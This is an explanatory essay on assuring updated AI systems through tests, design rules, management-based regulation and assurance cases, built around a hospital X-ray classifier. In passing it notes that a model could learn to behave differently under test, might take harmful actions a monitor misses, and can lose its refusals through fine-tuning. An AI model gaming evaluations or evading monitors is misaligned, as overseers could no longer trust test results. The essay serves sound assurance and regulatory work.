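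Their illustration is a knife "trained" on apples, broccoli and watermelons. It squashes crooked cucumbers and mostly fails outside the kitchen, so a buyer learns very little from the label "vegetable knife". A useful description would give the probability that the knife fails while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe, and a commercial kitchen would need its own figure. An equivalent description of the hospital's classifier would list the scanner models, the ways staff position patients and the patient groups that it covers. The list would also show when a test result no longer applies, for example when an X-ray comes from an unlisted scanner.

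Tests leave developers free to use any network and any training data, and they let a hospital compare two suppliers' systems on the same patients. They also expose designs that sound safe but aren't. For example, a test can show that a second classifier added as a backup misses the same patients as the first.

Nessler and colleagues want to base the pass mark on the risk. The provider of a trained model can start from the harm the hospital will tolerate and work out what score the model needs, whereas engineers usually estimate how likely a part is to fail and plan around that figure. The ten hospitals that share the classifier see 200 patients with tuberculosis a month. If radiologists find half of the unmarked cases and the hospitals will accept at most 10 undiagnosed patients a month, the classifier can leave at most 20 unmarked, so its recall must be at least 90%.

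This approach suits locked systems best, as Nessler and colleagues acknowledge. They think the minimum requirements could still hold after a small number of controlled updates, under certain conditions, but they specify neither the number nor the conditions. After those updates, they advise a new assessment. They consider it impossible to know or test in advance how systems that optimise themselves in use will behave, whether with statistics or any other functional assessment, so their argument is least useful for these systems, which change the most. Thomas Doms, one of the three authors, wrote as an employee of TÜV Austria, which sells testing and certification, but this doesn't make the statistics wrong.

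### The case for design rules

A design rule can cover versions of a system that don't exist yet. The hospital robot's stopping rule works with any driving software, so engineers verify it once. A provider that relies on tests has to repeat them for every version.

Rules can also prevent failures that nobody has seen. Suppose an agent that pays invoices adds a stray zero to 1 in 10,000 payments. A test on 2,995 invoices has only a 26% chance of including such a mistake. A rule that no payment may exceed the amount on the purchase order would stop all of these overpayments.

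Rules also work before there is any data. If the hospital opens a children's ward, it might need years to collect enough X-rays of sick children for a test, but it can send children's X-rays straight to the radiologist from the first day.

Nessler and colleagues concede that testing has considerable limits for chatbots. A tester can measure how an assistant responds to typical opening questions, but can't predict from a random sample of prompts whether a user who keeps rewording a request will eventually get the answer they want. A limit on which files the assistant can open still applies however often the user rewords the request.

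Design rules work only against dangers that someone can define. No such rule can make the classifier detect tuberculosis, so its performance on that main task has to be tested.

### Checking, ageing and cost

A specific design rule can be easier to check than a test score, although advocates of tests are right that a score is easier to check than a vague phrase like "appropriate redundancy". If a rule requires images from unknown scanners to go to the radiologist, an inspector can feed the classifier one such image and see within a minute whether the radiologist receives it. Checking that recall is above 90% takes about 1,450 X-rays, even if the classifier misses no cases.

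Certifiers might not check the score. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts in AI and certification in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Two said that certifiers examine whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. A third said that engineers normally assume one well-chosen test case can represent a whole class of similar cases, which may not hold for a trained model. Hand-picked test cases depend on this assumption, which random sampling avoids.

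Design rules can go out of date quickly. A rule that required a particular type of network would have become outdated over the past decade, and a rule written for fixed weights doesn't cover an agent's memory. Tests also go out of date, because attackers invent new methods and lists of scanner models become incomplete. A requirement's level of abstraction matters more than whether it is a design rule or a test. "Find 90% of patients with tuberculosis" and "stop before hitting the wall" will still make sense after several changes of technology, while a list of approved training methods probably won't.

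Testing costs small firms more per customer, because the number of cases needed depends on the claim being tested, not on how many customers the provider has. If an expert reading costs €20, then 1,450 X-rays cost €29,000. That is €290 per hospital for a provider with 100 customers and €14,500 for a provider with two. Testing twelve versions a year would cost €348,000.

Design rules aren't always cheaper than tests, since a formally verified monitor also costs the same however few customers share it. Vague requirements can be the most expensive option for a firm without lawyers. Fresz and colleagues interviewed experts who repeatedly asked for clear requirements, such as specific metrics, because they felt companies would otherwise lack the resources and information to comply. Shared test services and simple rules that need no new proof would help small firms.

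### The record in other industries

Regulators of food, chemicals and cars have faced this choice for decades. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out when each kind of rule tends to work. Its technology-based rules correspond to design requirements, and its management-based rules to process requirements. The AI examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind of rule | When it tends to work | Possible AI example |
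|---|---|---|
| Performance | The regulator can measure results cheaply | Reading handwritten postcodes, since a clerk can check any answer at once |
| Technology | Firms operate in similar ways and their methods change slowly | Delivery robots that all have to stop before hitting something |
| Management | Results are hard to measure and firms differ | An assistant that thousands of businesses use for different tasks |

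Much of AI seems to belong in the last row, because providers use different methods and change them often, and measuring results can take thousands of labelled cases. But Coglianese and Lazer also show that management-based rules are hard to enforce.

Their main example is food safety. American inspectors used to check meat by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes, and laboratory results could arrive after perishable food had left the plant. In the 1990s, regulators began requiring food companies to list the hazards at each stage of production, set limits at the points where they could control those hazards, and keep records. Companies wrote their own plans and didn't need advance approval.

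Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still didn't comply. FDA could visit processors only once a year. In about half of its visits, the product line it had chosen wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer add that a firm has little reason to write down a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find themselves, especially if it would be expensive to fix.

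Government inspectors were on site at meat plants at all times, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan. In the meantime, plants would have to either keep their old plans or make changes that would go unreviewed for years.

That problem would be worse for AI, since a provider can change a model every month, while a food plant seldom changes its equipment that often. Approving a change plan once, before the first update, reduces the number of reviews but still requires reviewers who can recognise a bad plan.

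The evidence from chemical pollution is more encouraging. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at just over 31,000 factories, some of which were subject to these rules. The regulated factories had larger decreases in the total weight of toxic chemicals released and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Planning can evidently change what firms do, and a Massachusetts law of this type didn't even require firms to carry out their plans, as Coglianese and Lazer note.

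However, the factories reported their own releases. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, better monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from changes in reporting.

The result also depends on a common unit, since a pound of a chemical is the same in every factory and every year. No public inventory records the robustness of AI systems in comparable units, so nobody could run the same study on them. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, favour wider use of such strategies but doubt that the gains are large or reliable enough to make them the main means of environmental protection. AI regulators have even less evidence to justify relying on planning alone.

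Tests have failed badly too. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting nearly half a million diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The software switched on full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

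American law already banned these devices, so a design rule had failed along with the test. Inspectors couldn't easily find a few lines of hidden code. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In December 2014, Volkswagen issued a software update that was supposed to fix it, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still far too high.

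For AI, the Volkswagen case supports testing under real conditions, using tests the provider can't predict, and retesting after any repair. The comparison isn't exact, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose. A model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and no line of code would reveal it.

Coglianese and Lazer point out that a regulator can use different kinds of rule for different parts of one problem. A standard for the classifier could set a performance threshold for recall, a design rule for unknown scanners and a process rule for labelling. Somebody then has to show that the parts together make an acceptable system.

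### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a general claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something an assessor can examine, such as a test result, a proof or a staffing record. In the framework that Kapusta and colleagues wrote for the US Department of Defense, the general claim is that the system, within its defined scope and throughout its life, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. A separate assurance plan describes how the developer will establish that claim and keep it valid. Kapusta and colleagues insist that approval depend on this continuing work.

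One advantage of an assurance case is that it combines evidence that separate teams usually collect. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, a security team looks for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both could approve the robot even though a misleading pattern in front of its camera might make it move dangerously. An assurance case needs a claim that the robot moves safely even when someone tampers with what it sees, and neither team's evidence would support that claim.

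For the hospital's classifier, the general claim might be that ten hospitals can safely use it to decide which chest X-rays radiologists read first. The table shows some of the claims beneath that one, with illustrative details.

| Claim | Evidence | After retraining | What else could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is above 85% | A test in which the classifier missed at most 11 of 120 patients | Invalid until a new test | New kinds of patient |
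| Recall among children is also above 85% | A separate test on children | Invalid until a new test | A new children's ward |
| Tiny deliberate changes to certain images don't alter the answer | A smoothing certificate for each image | Invalid, unless the provider can bound how often the versions disagree | Running the classifier without the added noise |
| X-rays from unknown scanners go straight to a radiologist | A check of a separate program that reads the scanner's name from the file | Survives if nobody changes the program | A scanner that records the wrong name |
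| Radiologists find at least 90% of the tuberculosis cases that the classifier leaves unmarked | Second readings of a random sample of unmarked X-rays | Needs a new check, because the remaining cases may be harder to see | Staff cuts or growing trust in the classifier |
| Labels for the test come from radiologists who haven't seen the classifier's results | Access logs at the test hospitals | The procedure survives, but each new batch needs its own logs | A change of software that displays the results |
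| The hospitals can return to the previous version within an hour | A rehearsal | Needs a new rehearsal | Scanners that only the new version can handle |

Only the claim about the scanner rule still holds after retraining without new evidence, because the rule is in a separate program. If the provider had trained the classifier itself to recognise unknown scanners, that claim would need new evidence too.

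The claims also affect each other. With 92% recall and radiologists who find half of the unmarked cases, 8 of 200 patients a month go undiagnosed, compared with 3 when recall is 85% and radiologists find 90%. A standard that set a threshold for recall alone would favor the first arrangement, even though it misses more patients. Nessler and colleagues observe that users often distrust such a system at first and later become overconfident, so the claim about radiologists could weaken even if the provider never updated the system.

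The scanner rule also makes the recall test more manageable. X-rays from unknown scanners never reach the classifier, so the test only has to cover known scanners. A design rule can reduce testing by narrowing the conditions under which a system operates.

An argument with many parts can be weaker than any one of them, because the doubts can add up. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of four claims may be only 80% sure that all four are true.

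### Keeping the case up to date

Car and aircraft engineers have worked on assurance cases, which they usually call safety cases, for longer than AI developers have. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products published in 2020, requires manufacturers to write a safety case. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case has to address, and calls for an independent assessment. It sets no general pass mark and prescribes no particular technology.

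UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims hold in use. If a manufacturer claims that its vehicle detects pedestrians in time to brake, one indicator could be how often it detects them too late. For the hospital, the share of cases that second readers find among unmarked X-rays would be an indicator for the claim about radiologists.

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli went further in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015). They proposed that engineers identify the parts of an argument most open to doubt, monitor data about them during operation, analyse how new data affect confidence in each claim, and change the system or the argument in response. In the hospital, an alarm about recall would automatically mark that claim and the general claim that depends on it as unsupported, but people would still have to decide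 whether the hospitals should stop using the classifier.

Researchers have since applied the idea to the most capable AI models. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four ways to argue that such a model won't cause a catastrophe:

- The model isn't capable of causing one.
- Controls around the model would prevent it.
- The model would behave well even though it could do serious harm.
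- Credible AI advisers judge that the model is safe.

An update affects each argument differently. The argument from inability fails once a new version is capable enough to cause the harm. Controls may remain in place, but a new model might take harmful actions that a monitor is worse at recognising. Claims about good behaviour need new evidence after almost any training, since even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a language model's refusals. If the advisers are themselves AI systems, the argument that relies on them also needs to be checked again when they are updated.

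*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) combines such arguments with the indicators in UL 4600, so that a change in an indicator shows which claims need review. It demonstrates this with a safety case about whether a model could help with cyberattacks. The demonstration shows how engineers could organise the work, but not that the resulting judgments would be correct.

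Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend towards confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and explaining away evidence that it isn't. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

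A British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case crashed over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved and had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI provider could make the same mistake by treating a year of harmless updates as proof that the next one will be harmless.

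Independent critics can reduce this bias, especially if the provider pays them to find counterexamples and has to answer each one in writing. Thresholds agreed in advance also help, because they specify which results would count against a claim. A provider that agreed to a limit of 11 missed patients can't easily explain away 15.

### What practitioners want from an audit

The most detailed recent work on what robustness audits should include is an October 2026 study by Owotogbe and colleagues. They screened 2,890 records and derived 43 requirements from the 74 papers they kept. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the ratings were in agreement, and every requirement had at least 71% support.

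Two practitioners pointed out a gap, which led to a 44th requirement. Under this requirement, an audit should identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on, consider what would happen if they changed, and state how limited access to them weakens its conclusions.

Owotogbe and colleagues call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining, changes in deployment, robustness failures and newly discovered attacks. Each reassessment should establish which earlier conclusions the change may have affected and whether the evidence still supports them, much as the table for the hospital does. About 84% of practitioners agreed with this requirement and 8% disagreed. A related requirement is that providers monitor systems in use against thresholds set in advance.

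Some practitioners objected to the details. One warned against a full reassessment after every minor change, and another against "over-burdening low risk systems". Owotogbe and colleagues agreed, and made reassessment depend on the risk and on whether the change could affect the claim. That is sensible, but the provider must again decide which changes are minor. It could start by measuring how often the old and new versions disagree, and run the full test if they disagree too often.

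Other practitioners objected to treating a safeguard as proof of robustness. They wanted auditors to examine whether it works, under which conditions, and how much it weakens other qualities. For example, a hospital shouldn't get credit for a backup plan that nobody has ever tried to use. The objection applies to design rules generally, because even when a rule is good, auditors must still test whether the provider has implemented it properly.

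The survey is weak evidence about how to run an audit. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people, of whom 143 replied. Of the 128 whose answers they kept, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and about four-fifths had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness. Only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. People also find it easy to agree that an audit "should" do something desirable when someone else will pay for it. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

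They advise standards and certification bodies to set common requirements for what a robustness claim must contain, the minimum evidence for it, how auditors report their findings and when they must reassess. They advise against mandating a single test, metric or threshold. The tests and thresholds would depend on the field and the risk, and providers would have to justify their choices.

This seems to conflict with Fresz and colleagues' interviews, in which experts asked for specific metrics. Even in the 2026 survey, 83% of practitioners supported standardised metrics, though this requirement also drew the most disagreement, at 11%. The two positions are compatible if a general standard sets the form of the claim and a standard for each field sets the numbers. For example, a chest-imaging standard could require every provider to report recall separately for adults and children, with a minimum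 for each.

Where no such standard exists, the provider has to propose its own threshold and has a reason to choose one its current version already meets. An assessor should therefore ask how many undiagnosed patients the threshold would allow and whether the hospitals have agreed to that number.
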